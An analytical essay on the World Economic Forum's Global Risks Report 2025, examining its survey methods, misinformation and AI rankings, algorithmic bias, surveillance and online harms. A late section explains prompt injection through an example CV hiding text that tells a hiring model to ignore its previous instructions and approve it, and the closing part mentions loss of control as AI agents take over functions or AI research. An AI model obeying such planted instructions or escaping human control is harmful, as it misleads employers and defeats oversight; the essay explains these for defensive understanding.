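# Misinformation and AI in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2025

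## How the report was made and what its survey asked

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 900 people from the Forum's network. They rated misinformation and disinformation the most severe global risk of the next two years, and most often named state-based armed conflict as the most likely source of a global crisis in 2025. They ranked adverse outcomes of AI technologies 31st of 33 risks over two years and sixth over ten years.

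The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva, best known for its meeting of politicians and executives each January in Davos. It dates from 1971 and employs more than 1,000 people, according to its *Our institutional framework*. In 2015 the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organization for public-private cooperation.

The Forum has published the Global Risks Report every year since 2006 and released the 20th edition on 15 January 2025. Mark Elsner, the Forum's head of global risks, and Grace Atkinson, a specialist on his team, developed it under the managing director, Saadia Zahidi. Earlier editions had two commercial partners, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich Insurance Group. The Forum produced the 2025 edition alone, though a former employee of each company sat on the advisory board.

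The report's rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). The chapters around them are commentary, for which the writers drew on 59 colleagues at the Forum and 96 outside experts, consulted in workshops, community meetings and private interviews between April and November 2024. AI gets much more attention in the commentary than its 31st place in the survey would suggest.

### What counted as a risk

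The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It does not specify what proportion is "significant" or set a minimum likelihood. The 33 risks also vary widely in breadth. One entry covers only inflation, while another covers every kind of harm that AI might do.

The Global Risks Report 2025 defines misinformation and disinformation as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks and significantly shifts public opinion towards distrust of facts and authority. The definition includes imposter, manipulated and fabricated content. Because it requires an effect on opinion, a false story that millions of people read but nobody believes does not qualify. Respondents therefore scored the harm done by false information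 that has already shifted public opinion, and their scores reveal little about how often such shifts happen.

The Global Risks Report 2025 defines "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as any negative consequence, intended or unintended, of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The definition mentions generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) but gives no examples of harm. Respondents had to think of their own, so some may have had job losses in mind and others a machine that nobody could switch off.

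These two entries overlap. Suppose someone uses a generative model to fabricate a video of an election official destroying ballots, and the millions who see it stop trusting the count. That is misinformation by the first definition and a harm from AI by the second, and the Forum published no rule for choosing between them. Respondents could count the video under either heading or both when they scored every risk separately, but under only one when they had to pick a single risk. A low average for AI is thus weak evidence that respondents worried little about AI, since the misinformation score may include some of that worry and the published figures don't separate it. The Forum connects the two risks in the preface, calling AI-made content "a formidable opponent" for anyone trying to combat false information.

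Online harms, a new entry in 2025, covers digital behaviour that threatens people's emotional or mental health, and the weakening of protection against it. The Forum's examples are online child sexual abuse, online harassment and cyber bullying.

State-based armed conflict covers the use of force between states, or between a state and another armed group, when it amounts to war or to organized, sustained violence. The Forum includes conventional wars between countries, proxy wars, civil wars, guerrilla warfare, terrorism, genocide and assassinations. This very wide category used to be narrower.

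### How the Forum turned answers into ranks

For the current-year ranking, the Forum gave each respondent the list of 33 risks and asked them to pick the one "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2025". Respondents could also write in another risk. The Forum then ranked the risks by how many people picked each one. Armed conflict came first with 23%, or roughly 209 of the 909 people who answered.

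A count like this records only first choices. If every respondent had considered misinformation the second most likely source of a crisis, it would have received no votes and tied for last place.

For the two-year and ten-year rankings, the Forum asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They did this once for the period to 2027 and again for the period to 2035, so anyone who finished gave 66 scores. For each period, the Forum took the simple average of each risk's scores and ranked the risks by that average. It also asked anyone who gave a risk a 7 which aspects of it were most worrying.

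Ranking risks by their average score favors those that respondents broadly agree on. A risk that half the respondents score at 7 and half at 1 averages 4, so it ranks below a risk that everybody scores at 5. If respondents split that way over AI, the ranking would not show it.

Respondents gave no probabilities in either part. In the first, two people who thought a major war was the most likely crisis would have given the same answer, even if one put its chance at 90% and the other at 10%. In the second, the Forum defined severity as the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale, but "likely impact" could mean either the damage if the risk comes about or that damage discounted by the chance that it never does. A respondent who thought an AI disaster would be terrible but very unlikely before 2027 could reasonably have answered 7 on the first reading or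 2 on the second.

The Forum does not use "severity" consistently. Its definition of an "under-the-radar risk", roughly one that is growing or is already worse than people perceive it to be, treats likelihood as part of severity. Its overview of methods also says respondents judged severity over one, two and ten years, although for the one-year horizon they only picked a risk. The 2025 and 2027 rankings come from different questions, so a risk that ranks fourth for 2025 and first for 2027 has not necessarily risen.

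Respondents also answered questions about which risks set off others, how best to reduce risks, and the general outlook for the world. The rankings do not use these answers.

### Who answered

The Forum collected answers from 2 September to 18 October 2024. It received 1,112 responses and kept 909. Each response had to include at least one answer beyond the respondent's personal details and take at least two minutes. The Forum used browser cookies to detect people who had submitted more than once, and dropped partial responses whose IP address and personal details overlapped with those of a complete one.

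These rules sensibly remove blanks and duplicates, but they require little effort from respondents. Someone who entered all 66 severity scores in two minutes, spending under two seconds on each, would have passed.

All 909 respondents picked a risk for 2025, but only 780 went on to score severity. The World Economic Forum includes in the 780 anyone who scored at least one risk for one period. It does not publish how many people scored each risk, so the averages for AI and for misinformation may each rest on somewhat fewer than 780 people. In later parts of the survey, 596 people answered questions on how risks trigger one another, and 461 answered questions on how to reduce them.

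Europe supplied 39.7% of the sample and Northern America 16.1%, so more than half the answers came from two regions with about a seventh of the world's people. Latin America and the Caribbean supplied 12.1%, Southern Asia 9% and Sub-Saharan Africa 5.6%. Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, supplied 4.4%, or about 40 people. Business accounted for 36% of respondents, academia for 19% and government for 17%; most of the rest worked in civil society or international organizations. Men made up 61.1% of respondents. A little over half of the respondents were in their forties or fifties, and 14% were under 30. The Forum gave every respondent equal weight in the global rankings, so the rankings are not adjusted for these imbalances.

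The World Economic Forum calls the survey's respondents "experts" and, in the preface, "global leaders". They came from what it calls its multistakeholder communities, the networks of organizations and individuals that it convenes throughout the year. The Forum did not select them for knowledge of AI, and its rules for keeping a response did not test for it. It recorded each respondent's area of expertise, but the profile it published covers only gender, region, age and type of organization, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 780 work on AI.

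The Forum did not publish how many people it invited to take the survey, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. It thanks the Institute of Risk Management, its Indian counterpart and the charity Oxfam for support with the survey, but does not describe that support.

### What changed from the 2024 edition

The Forum and most people who write about its rankings compare them from year to year, but only some of these comparisons are sound.

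The current-year ranking is the hardest to compare across editions. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), respondents could choose up to five risks from a separate list of 20. That list included "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" but no other harm from AI. A year later, respondents could choose only one risk, from the main list of 33, which had separate entries for misinformation and AI. Extreme weather came first in 2024 with 66% of respondents, and armed conflict came first in 2025 with 23%, but the change in how many risks respondents could choose means this gap doesn't show a change in opinion. The Forum nevertheless reports that armed conflict rose from eighth place to first. Respondents may have become that much more worried about war, but the rise is poor evidence of it because the question, the list and the wording of the conflict option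 all changed at once.

The severity question stayed the same, so the two-year and ten-year rankings are safer to compare between editions for risks whose definitions did not change. The definitions of misinformation and AI are the same in both editions. However, AI has had its own entry only since the 2024 edition. Before that, the Forum included it in a general entry on "frontier technologies", along with quantum computing and biotechnology.

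The 2025 survey's armed conflict category combines risks that the 2024 survey listed separately. In 2024, "Interstate armed conflict" covered only force between states. (The 2025 appendix mistakenly gives this old name as "Intrastate armed conflict", which reverses its meaning.) Civil wars, guerrilla warfare and coups came under a separate entry on intrastate violence, and terrorist attacks had their own entry. The broader category gives respondents more to worry about, so the change may explain some of the risk's move from fifth to third in the two-year ranking.

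The Forum also changed its entry on cyber risks, but by narrowing it. In 2024, "Cyber insecurity" included cybercrime such as ransomware and data theft. For 2025, the Forum moved cybercrime to an economic entry on crime and illicit activity and renamed the rest "Cyber espionage and warfare". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) restored the name "Cyber insecurity".

The list went from 34 risks to 33. The Forum added online harms, merged terrorism into armed conflict, and folded the concentration of technological power into a broader entry on strategic resources. It also split inequality from lack of economic opportunity and combined the latter with unemployment, which did not change the total.

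The sample shrank by about two-fifths, much more than the list did. The World Economic Forum kept 1,490 responses for the 2024 edition, of which 1,312 included severity scores. For the 2025 edition it kept 909, of which 780 included them. The Forum gives no reason for the drop.

### The Executive Opinion Survey

The World Economic Forum also draws on its Executive Opinion Survey, which is much larger than the GRPS and ran between April and August 2024. Over 11,000 business leaders in 121 economies each named the five risks they thought most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. They chose from a list of 34 risks, similar to the GRPS list but adapted to single countries. It includes misinformation and AI outcomes, has separate entries for terrorist attacks and cyber insecurity, and omits online harms. The executives did not score severity or judge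 risks to the world as a whole, so their answers show what worries them at home but cannot directly confirm or correct the global rankings. The Forum ranks each country's risks by how often executives selected them. For groups such as the G20, it takes a simple average of the members' ranks, so small economies count as much as large ones.

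## What respondents ranked highest, and how much the ranks mean

Misinformation and disinformation ranked first over two years, but fourth for 2025 and fifth over ten years. State-based armed conflict ranked first for 2025, with 23% of picks against 14% for second-placed extreme weather, but third over two years and 12th over ten.

The ranks below are out of 33. The first three columns of ranks come from the 2025 edition and the other three from the 2026 edition, for which the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people.

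| Risk | For 2025 | To 2027 | To 2035 | For 2026 | To 2028 | To 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 4th | 1st | 5th | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 13th | 31st | 6th | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Online harms | 29th | 14th or 15th | outside top 10 | 32nd | 12th | 18th |
| State-based armed conflict | 1st | 3rd | 12th | 2nd | 5th | 12th |

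The two-year place for online harms in the 2025 edition follows from the changes in rank that the Forum published a year later.

In the 2025 edition, respondents gave all 33 risks a higher average score over ten years than over two, so a lower rank over ten years doesn't mean they expected a problem to ease. Armed conflict fell nine places because the scores of other risks, many of them environmental, rose more. It came third over two years with an average of 4.6, while pollution came only tenth over ten years with 5.1.

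### AI's move from 31st to sixth

In the autumn 2024 survey, respondents ranked AI 31st for the period to 2027 and sixth for the period to 2035. The two ranks therefore don't show a change of opinion since the previous edition, although the World Economic Forum's *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world*, a web page introducing a video, encourages that reading by describing "a significant shift in perceptions about AI risks".

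AI's rank changed little across three editions of the World Economic Forum's report. It was 29th on the two-year list and sixth on the ten-year list in the 2024 edition, 31st and sixth in 2025, and 30th and fifth in 2026.

In the 2024 edition, the Forum suggested that the gap between the two horizons arose because respondents had in mind harms of a "systemic or even existential nature", which would arrive as AI spread through economies and political systems. In the 2025 edition, it warned against complacency. In the 2026 edition, it proposed that respondents see AI risks either as still fairly distant or as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

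Another result in the 2026 survey gives some support to the idea that AI risk seems distant. Asked about the general outlook for technological risks, 32% of respondents expected it to be calm or stable over two years, compared with 18% over ten years.

Respondents may count some of AI's harms under other risks, since the definitions overlap so much, but that alone cannot explain why AI ranks 25 places higher over ten years than over two. Someone who counts AI-made fake videos as misinformation when thinking about 2027 would presumably do the same for 2035. Respondents must also expect AI to do more damage later, or damage of a kind that no other entry covers. The survey has no question that would distinguish between these possibilities.

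### Why AI came 13th for 2025 but 31st over two years

AI ranked 13th on the current-year list but only 31st over the two years that begin with 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from how the Forum calculated the ranks. The current-year list counts first choices, so a small group of very worried people can move a risk well up it. The same group would barely affect the two-year list, which uses an average.

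At most about 22 of the 909 respondents picked AI, since it ranked 13th and inequality, in tenth place, got 2% of the picks. That was enough to put AI ahead of 20 other risks because respondents had spread their remaining picks so thinly. If all 22 went on to score AI at 7 when they would otherwise have given it a 3, they would have raised its two-year average, among 780 people, by about 0.1.

Pollution and online harms show the same effect in reverse. Pollution ranked 28th for 2025 but sixth over two years, and online harms ranked 29th and about 14th. Very few respondents chose either as the most likely crisis of 2025, but many scored them fairly high on the two-year question. The two questions also ask about different things, so the counting method may not explain the whole gap.

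So few respondents picked AI that its exact place on the current-year list means very little. If a handful of people had chosen differently, it could have finished several places higher or lower. The change in its share by the next edition is more informative, because the Forum kept the question the same. In the 2026 edition, AI rose to eighth as its share doubled to 4%, or roughly 50 respondents. That is still a modest number of people, and the two samples may differ in ways the Forum has not described. Even so, the increase is the best sign in the Forum's data that worry about AI grew during 2025.

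The United Nations found something similar when it surveyed 1,300 stakeholders across 155 countries for its 2026 risk report. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies "rose sharply".

### How far apart neighbouring ranks are

A ranking gives the order of the risks without the distances between them. For a few risks the World Economic Forum also printed the share of respondents who gave each score, so anyone can redo the calculation. For armed conflict over two years, 14% gave a 7, 16% a 6, 23% a 5, 19% a 4, 19% a 3, 7% a 2 and 2% a 1. The average is:

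(0.14 × 7) + (0.16 × 6) + (0.23 × 5) + (0.19 × 4) + (0.19 × 3) + (0.07 × 2) + (0.02 × 1) = 4.58

The Forum rounds this to 4.6. Respondents disagreed a lot. About one in seven gave armed conflict the highest possible score, while more than a quarter gave it a 3 or less. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is about 1.56.

That spread gives an estimate of the sampling error, or how much the average might have differed if chance had produced a different set of respondents. Dividing 1.56 by the square root of 780 gives a standard error of about 0.056, and doubling that gives the usual 95% margin of roughly 0.1 either way. Armed conflict's average could easily have been anywhere between about 4.5 and 4.7.

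Societal polarization, in fourth place, also averaged 4.6. Both averages are rounded, so the actual gap between the two risks is less than 0.1. The same people scored both, so some of the chance error cancels out in the comparison. But if respondents' scores for the two risks had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 0.11. Unless the correlation was much higher, the gap between third and fourth place is within the margin of error.

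Misinformation's first place is the report's best-known result, but the Forum didn't print average scores for misinformation or AI. It only plotted them as points on a chart. Misinformation must have averaged at least about 4.6 in the two-year ranking, because it placed above armed conflict, and AI must have averaged at least 5.1 in the ten-year ranking, because it placed above pollution. But readers can't tell from the printed figures whether misinformation led extreme weather by a tiny margin or by a third of a point.

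The margin of 0.1 also covers only random sampling error, and the Forum did not draw its respondents at random from the group whose views it wanted to measure. It surveyed its own network, and the people who replied may differ from those who ignored the invitation. If members of that network worry more about misinformation than other experts do, the average will overstate how much experts in general worry about it. Surveying ten times as many members would shrink the calculated margin to about 0.03 but would not correct this bias.

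### Whether worry about war really jumped

Armed conflict rose in the current-year ranking from eighth in the 2024 edition to first in 2025. The World Economic Forum connects this rise with the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan, but the new survey question could have produced the same rise even if respondents' views had not changed.

Suppose that in both years 23% of respondents considered war the most likely crisis and nobody else would have put it in their top five. In the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five risks, so many other risks could have ranked above war by being the third or fourth choice of half the sample. In the 2025 edition, respondents could choose only one risk, and the same 23% would have put war first.

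The severity rankings are a better test. Armed conflict rose from fifth to third in the two-year ranking, and the World Economic Forum reports a rise from 15th to 12th in the ten-year ranking. Both changes are in the direction the Forum describes, but they are far smaller than a move from eighth to first, and the broader 2025 category may explain part of them.

Changes to a category can move its rank a long way, as the entry on crime seems to show. In the ten-year ranking, it was 31st in the 2024 edition, 15th in 2025, when it included cybercrime, and 29th in 2026, when "Cyber insecurity" was back on the list. The wording is a much more likely cause than a brief rise in concern about crime in the 2030s. Wording may also have raised the rank of armed conflict.

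The current-year question did not change from 2025 to 2026, so the shares are easier to compare. Armed conflict fell from 23% to 14%, a drop too large to put down to chance in samples of this size. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and investment controls as weapons, took first place with 18%.

### Differences by age, employer and region

Younger respondents worried more about the economy than older ones. For 2025, people under 30 ranked an economic downturn third, those in their thirties fourth and those in their forties fifth. It did not make the top ten among people aged 60 or over. Misinformation was among the top 12 current risks in all six age groups, while AI made the top 12 in three. In the 2026 edition's two-year outlook, younger groups were more concerned about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation, which came first overall.

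The World Economic Forum also split the answers by type of organization: business, government, academia, civil society and international organizations. All five groups ranked misinformation among their top ten risks over both two and ten years. None had AI in its top ten over two years, but every group except academia did over ten. The academics' ten-year list included armed conflict and involuntary migration. Their omission of AI is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them study it.

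AI reached the ten-year top five only in the Middle East and Northern Africa and in South-Eastern Asia. Misinformation reached it in only two of the eight regions, Europe and South-Eastern Asia, but still ranked fifth worldwide, probably in part because so many respondents were European.

Many of these groups are tiny, with 46 respondents from South-Eastern Asia and 42 aged over 70. If scores in a group of 46 varied as much as the whole sample's scores for armed conflict, the margin of error on the group's average would be almost half a point, which could cover many places in the ranking. On the current-year list, each respondent over 70 accounts for more than 2% of that group's picks. The split over AI between academics and everybody else is based on more respondents and deserves more attention than any one region's top five.

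### What business leaders named

Business leaders in the Executive Opinion Survey most often named an economic downturn as a threat to their own country over the next two years, but it ranked only 19th in the GRPS for the same period.

Executives ranked misinformation among the top five threats in 13 of the 121 economies, including India, Germany and Canada, and between sixth and tenth in another 30. It did not make the top ten in the other 78. Executives in high-income countries were generally more likely to name it than those in poorer ones. Armed conflict ranked first in 12 countries, including Armenia, Israel, Kazakhstan and Poland, most of which are near a war or have a hostile neighbour. AI ranked first in two, Indonesia and Azerbaijan.

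These answers don't contradict the global ranking. A factory owner in Ghana can believe that false information is the world's worst problem and still expect a recession to do more harm at home. But the executives far outnumbered the GRPS respondents and mostly named other risks, so "the world's leaders fear misinformation most" is not a fair summary of the Forum's evidence.

### The survey's record and its uses

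The Forum concedes in the 2025 edition that respondents two years earlier "overlooked" armed conflict as a leading risk for the period to 2025, even though they answered in the months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By autumn 2024, respondents considered armed conflict the most likely crisis of 2025.

Respondents did somewhat better at anticipating trade conflict, though they became most worried about it after it had arrived. In autumn 2024 they ranked geoeconomic confrontation third for 2025 and ninth for the two-year outlook, up from 14th. After what the World Economic Forum calls "a year of heightened uncertainty over trade policy", respondents for the next edition ranked it first for both the current year and the two-year outlook.

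The two-year ranks of economic risks also seem to follow the news. Inflation was seventh in the 2024 edition, 29th in 2025 and 21st in 2026. Economic downturn went from ninth to 19th to 11th. In a review of 20 years of its reports, the Forum describes economic risks as volatile in the rankings. Some of that volatility is reasonable, since people should update when prices stop rising. But a company that used the 2025 list to plan for 2027 would have treated inflation as a minor risk, and a year later the Forum's respondents ranked it eight places higher.

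It is difficult to check the survey's foresight more strictly because respondents gave no probabilities and the Forum did not define a "material crisis". Whatever happens by 2027, misinformation's first place cannot be judged right or wrong as a weather forecast can. In the United Nations survey, 36% of respondents expect a large-scale war within one year. That figure is still a count of opinions, but it is a little closer to testable because it has a date.

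The best case for the Forum's survey is that it records what a particular set of influential people worry about. Some of them run companies, ministries and international organizations, and their worries affect where money and attention go, even if those worries are unfounded. An official seeking funding for AI safety work should find it useful to know that this network treats AI as a problem for the 2030s. It matters less for that purpose that the sample isn't random, though it would still help to know how many respondents control a budget.

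The ten-year results are also fairly repeatable. Extreme weather came first in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, and misinformation and AI stayed between fourth and sixth, even though the number of respondents changed a great deal. That would be very unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. But this stability doesn't justify the Forum's inference that "little has been achieved" in reducing the risks, because people's opinions about 2035 can stay the same while the risks get better or worse, particularly if many of the same people answer the survey each autumn.

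## What the report says about algorithmic bias, online harms and surveillance

Algorithmic bias is not one of the 33 ranked risks, so no respondent scored it. The World Economic Forum discusses it in the report's commentary, mainly in section 1.5, "Technology and polarization". The Forum's staff drew on outside experts for the commentary, but they don't say which claims came from the experts or whether any experts disagreed. In that section, the Forum illustrates its argument with examples, and the survey results it quotes don't test the argument.

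### The argument of section 1.5

Generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce and harder to tell from real content. False content and polarization reinforce each other, and the Forum argues that both make biased algorithms more likely. People also leave more and more digital records, which make it easier for governments, companies and criminals to monitor them, and all three have more reason to do so in a polarized society.

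The section has 23 endnotes, seven of which cite the World Economic Forum's own publications. The notes support the background better than the argument. The Forum cites the International Telecommunication Union for the number of people online (5.5 billion) and the Reuters Institute for the finding that only 40% of people across 47 countries trust most news. It uses the second figure to illustrate "low and declining trust in media", to which it says polarization contributes. But one year's figure can't show a decline or its cause.

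The Forum cites one of its own articles for the claim that AI greatly increases the reach and impact of disinformation campaigns. AI has clearly made false content cheaper to produce, but that doesn't mean more people see it or believe it.

The argument that misinformation leads to biased algorithms is weaker still. The Forum says that misinformation and algorithmic bias can cause each other, citing a 2022 article by Donghee Shin and colleagues on bias and disinformation in the media. It gives no source for its further claim that bias will spread as polarization and falsehood grow. That could happen, for example, if a model learned a false claim about an ethnic group from social media and a landlord then used the model to screen tenants. But an algorithm can become biased without any misinformation, as the Forum's own examples show.

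### How an algorithm becomes biased

One of these examples is about hiring. Suppose a company trains a model on the bios of people it once considered good candidates, all of them men. The model learns what the bios have in common, including some things that have more to do with being a man than with being good at the job. Deleting the word "male" from every bio wouldn't fix this, because a sports club or a career without a break can carry much the same information.

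The bias is less obvious in the education example, where developers train a model on what people have spent on education without allowing for the fact that some minority groups typically spend less. The Forum doesn't say what the model is for, but a government could, for example, use it to award scholarships. If the model used low spending as a sign of low interest, it would pass over children whose parents simply had less money. This could happen even if the spending records were accurate, because they don't measure interest.

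The Forum says only that racial bias "can be a concern" in predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. It cites a report to the UN Human Rights Council. The usual worry is a feedback loop. If two districts have equal crime but police patrol one twice as heavily, they will record more offences there. A program trained on those records will direct even more officers to that district, and the next year's records will appear to confirm its forecast.

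The Forum adds that synthetic data, artificial records that developers create to balance a dataset, can introduce new biases. It also warns that the risks grow when no human takes part in a decision. That is reasonable, but human involvement is a limited safeguard. In its 2026 edition, the Forum points out that military officers who interpret AI outputs are prone to confirmation bias, and busy recruiters are presumably prone to it too.

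These mechanisms are all plausible, but the Forum names no hiring system or police force and gives no error rates, so its examples can't show how common algorithmic bias is or whether it is increasing. An audit could provide that evidence, for example by sending a hiring system pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and counting how often the two get different results.

### The forecast about political identity

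The section's most specific forecast is that algorithmic bias against people's political identity "could come into focus more" in the two years to 2027. The Forum suggests that someone might deliberately use such bias to influence who gets a public-sector job, a public service or a loan. It adds that others can increasingly work out people's political views from their online activity, even against their will. It cites one paper for both points, Uwe Peters's *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022).

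Governments have long rewarded supporters and punished opponents. AI could let them do this with much less labour, since a ministry that once needed many clerks to read applicants' correspondence could have a model score their posts overnight. The Forum's forecast is therefore credible, but it is too vague to be proved wrong. It names no country where this has happened or seems likely to happen.

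Deliberate discrimination also differs from the hiring and education examples, where the developers want a fair system but fail to build one. A system that a government designed to reject opposition supporters would be working as intended, and better training data would only make it more effective.

### The SQL injection example

The World Economic Forum also describes algorithms as an entry point for "cyberattacks that use disinformation". It gives the poor example of SQL injection, which it describes as manipulating inputs to produce incorrect results or compromise training data.

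SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When a visitor types a name into a website, a badly written program may paste the text straight into a database command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. The attacker may then be able to read or change everything the database holds. The attack doesn't require an AI model or depend on anyone believing something false.

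The usual term for corrupting training data is data poisoning, which the Forum uses in the 2026 edition. An attacker can poison data without breaking into anything, for instance by publishing misleading web pages that a developer later collects. The Forum's description is still possible, because SQL injection could compromise training data stored in a vulnerable database.

The closest equivalent for a language model's inputs is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

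SQL injection and prompt injection need different defences. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as a single text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds. A company that took the Forum's example literally might secure its database but leave its hiring model open to prompt injection by an applicant.

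### Surveillance

The Forum traces its concern about surveillance to governments' increasing reliance on technology companies for services such as taxation and voter registration. As a result, both governments and companies hold a great deal of data about citizens, and the companies often have better access to it. Rising computing power makes the data easier to search. The Forum accepts that analysing the data can also improve public services if there are effective legal limits and both governments and companies earn people's trust.

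The report gives less support for its claim that polarization will drive more surveillance. It cites no source for this, and its section on armed conflict suggests that governments will watch their citizens more closely in the name of national security, which is a more direct motive.

The Forum also says that censorship and surveillance rose five places in the two-year ranking, to 16th, "showing that concern respondents have around this issue is real and growing". But a risk can rise because others fall. Inflation and economic downturn ranked above censorship and surveillance in the 2024 edition and below it in 2025, which accounts for two of the five places.

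Business leaders seem less worried about surveillance. In the Executive Opinion Survey of 121 economies, it ranked fourth in Nicaragua and made the top 15 in only eight others. Some executives in the countries where surveillance is worst may have been reluctant to name it as a threat.

### Online harms

The Forum had just added online harms to its survey, but section 1.5 mentions the risk in only one sentence, which refers to a diagram linking it with surveillance, polarization and misinformation. Online harms also appear in a chart of ten risks that respondents thought public education could help reduce. The section doesn't discuss any of the harms in the Forum's definition, such as child sexual abuse.

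The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that works to disrupt the spread of child sexual abuse imagery, has since recorded an increase in one of these harms. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 a year earlier, and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

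These totals imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. But Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, which was 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) hotline recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These images still harm real children, because offenders often train models on pictures of them and create new images of known victims. The IWF can count only the images its analysts find, so its figures depend partly on where they look.

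The American figures are larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and online companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. NCMEC had earlier put the 2025 figure at 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that anyone could act on. Just over 7,000 reports, or about 2% of the revised total, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. About 12,000 more concerned abuse material that companies had found in training data.

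In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

### AI and biological weapons

The Forum's gravest warning about AI, in a section on biotechnology, is that it will make biological weapons easier and cheaper to develop over the next decade, including for terrorists. The Forum considers scientific expertise the main barrier, since a laboratory costs relatively little, and expects that barrier to weaken. It acknowledges that turning a dangerous substance into a usable weapon takes considerable expertise of a different kind. It adds that governments can't monitor biological materials as easily as nuclear ones.

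The Forum's main evidence about AI is a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. The molecules were chemical agents, so the experiment supports the claim about biological weapons only by analogy. The survey lists harms from "frontier technologies", including biotechnology, separately, so respondents who feared an AI-assisted pandemic may have counted it there.

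### The three remedies

At the end of section 1.5, the World Economic Forum recommends more training for people who build and use algorithms, more funding for digital literacy, and better accountability and transparency.

The case for training assumes that methods for "significantly debiasing" algorithms already exist and that organizations merely fail to apply them consistently. The Forum cites a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article by Josh Feast, written before companies began using large language models widely, which describes three kinds of method. Developers can adjust the data before training a model, for example by giving more weight to groups with few records. They can penalize the model during training for treating groups differently, or change its outputs afterwards, for example by altering the score a person needs to pass.

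These methods can reduce a bias once somebody has decided how to measure it, but that decision is often the hard part. Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and tests it on 100 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |

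The model wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who won't reoffend, but only 5% of those in group B. It still looks fair by two other sensible measures: in both groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

Better programming can't remove this gap while keeping the other two figures equal, unless the model makes no mistakes. With those figures fixed, the rate of false alarms depends only on the ratio of reoffenders to everybody else, which is 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B. Developers can learn about this trade-off in a course, but someone still has to decide which inequality matters most. Training would also do little about the deliberate political bias that the Forum predicts.

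The Forum supports its case for digital literacy with its survey, in which respondents thought public education had more potential against misinformation and polarization than against any other risk. These are opinions about what might work, and the Forum cites no trial of any programme. Its suggestions cover two-factor authentication, app permissions and recognizing phishing. These protect people's accounts, but they don't help an applicant rejected by a biased model or a girl whose classmate has faked a nude picture of her.

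To improve accountability, the Forum suggests supervisory boards, human oversight, published information about a model's risks, and labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. These measures are the most useful of its proposals for accidental bias, because they make somebody responsible for looking for it. Labels are less promising against disinformation campaigns, since the people who run them have no reason to label their content. None of these proposals would limit what a government may collect about its citizens, even though the Forum says legal limits help determine whether surveillance is benign.

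### What other editions said about AI

None of the six in-depth sections in the 2025 edition is about AI as a whole, but the editions before and after it each have one that is.

In the 2024 edition's section "AI in charge", the World Economic Forum focused on power. It warned that a few companies and countries would control the technology and that poorer countries would fall further behind. It also warned that using AI in military decisions could accidentally escalate a conflict, with "potentially existential consequences" if states built it into nuclear weapons. Another section included an estimate that employers would create 69 million jobs and cut 83 million over five years.

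The World Economic Forum returned to military escalation in the 2026 edition's "AI at large" and discussed employment at much greater length. It quoted one forecast of 78 million more jobs worldwide by 2030, and another that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. It also considered whether people without work would lose their sense of purpose. It called loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", and suggested that this could happen gradually as AI agents take over more functions, or faster if they take over AI research.

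The 2025 edition has no comparable discussion of job losses or loss of control. It mentions automation in its definition of unemployment, and its section on ageing societies discusses the risk of having too few workers. The Forum probably didn't want to repeat the previous year's chapter, and in 2026 it said it was revisiting the subject after two years of rapid development. So the omission is weak evidence that its staff considered these risks unimportant.

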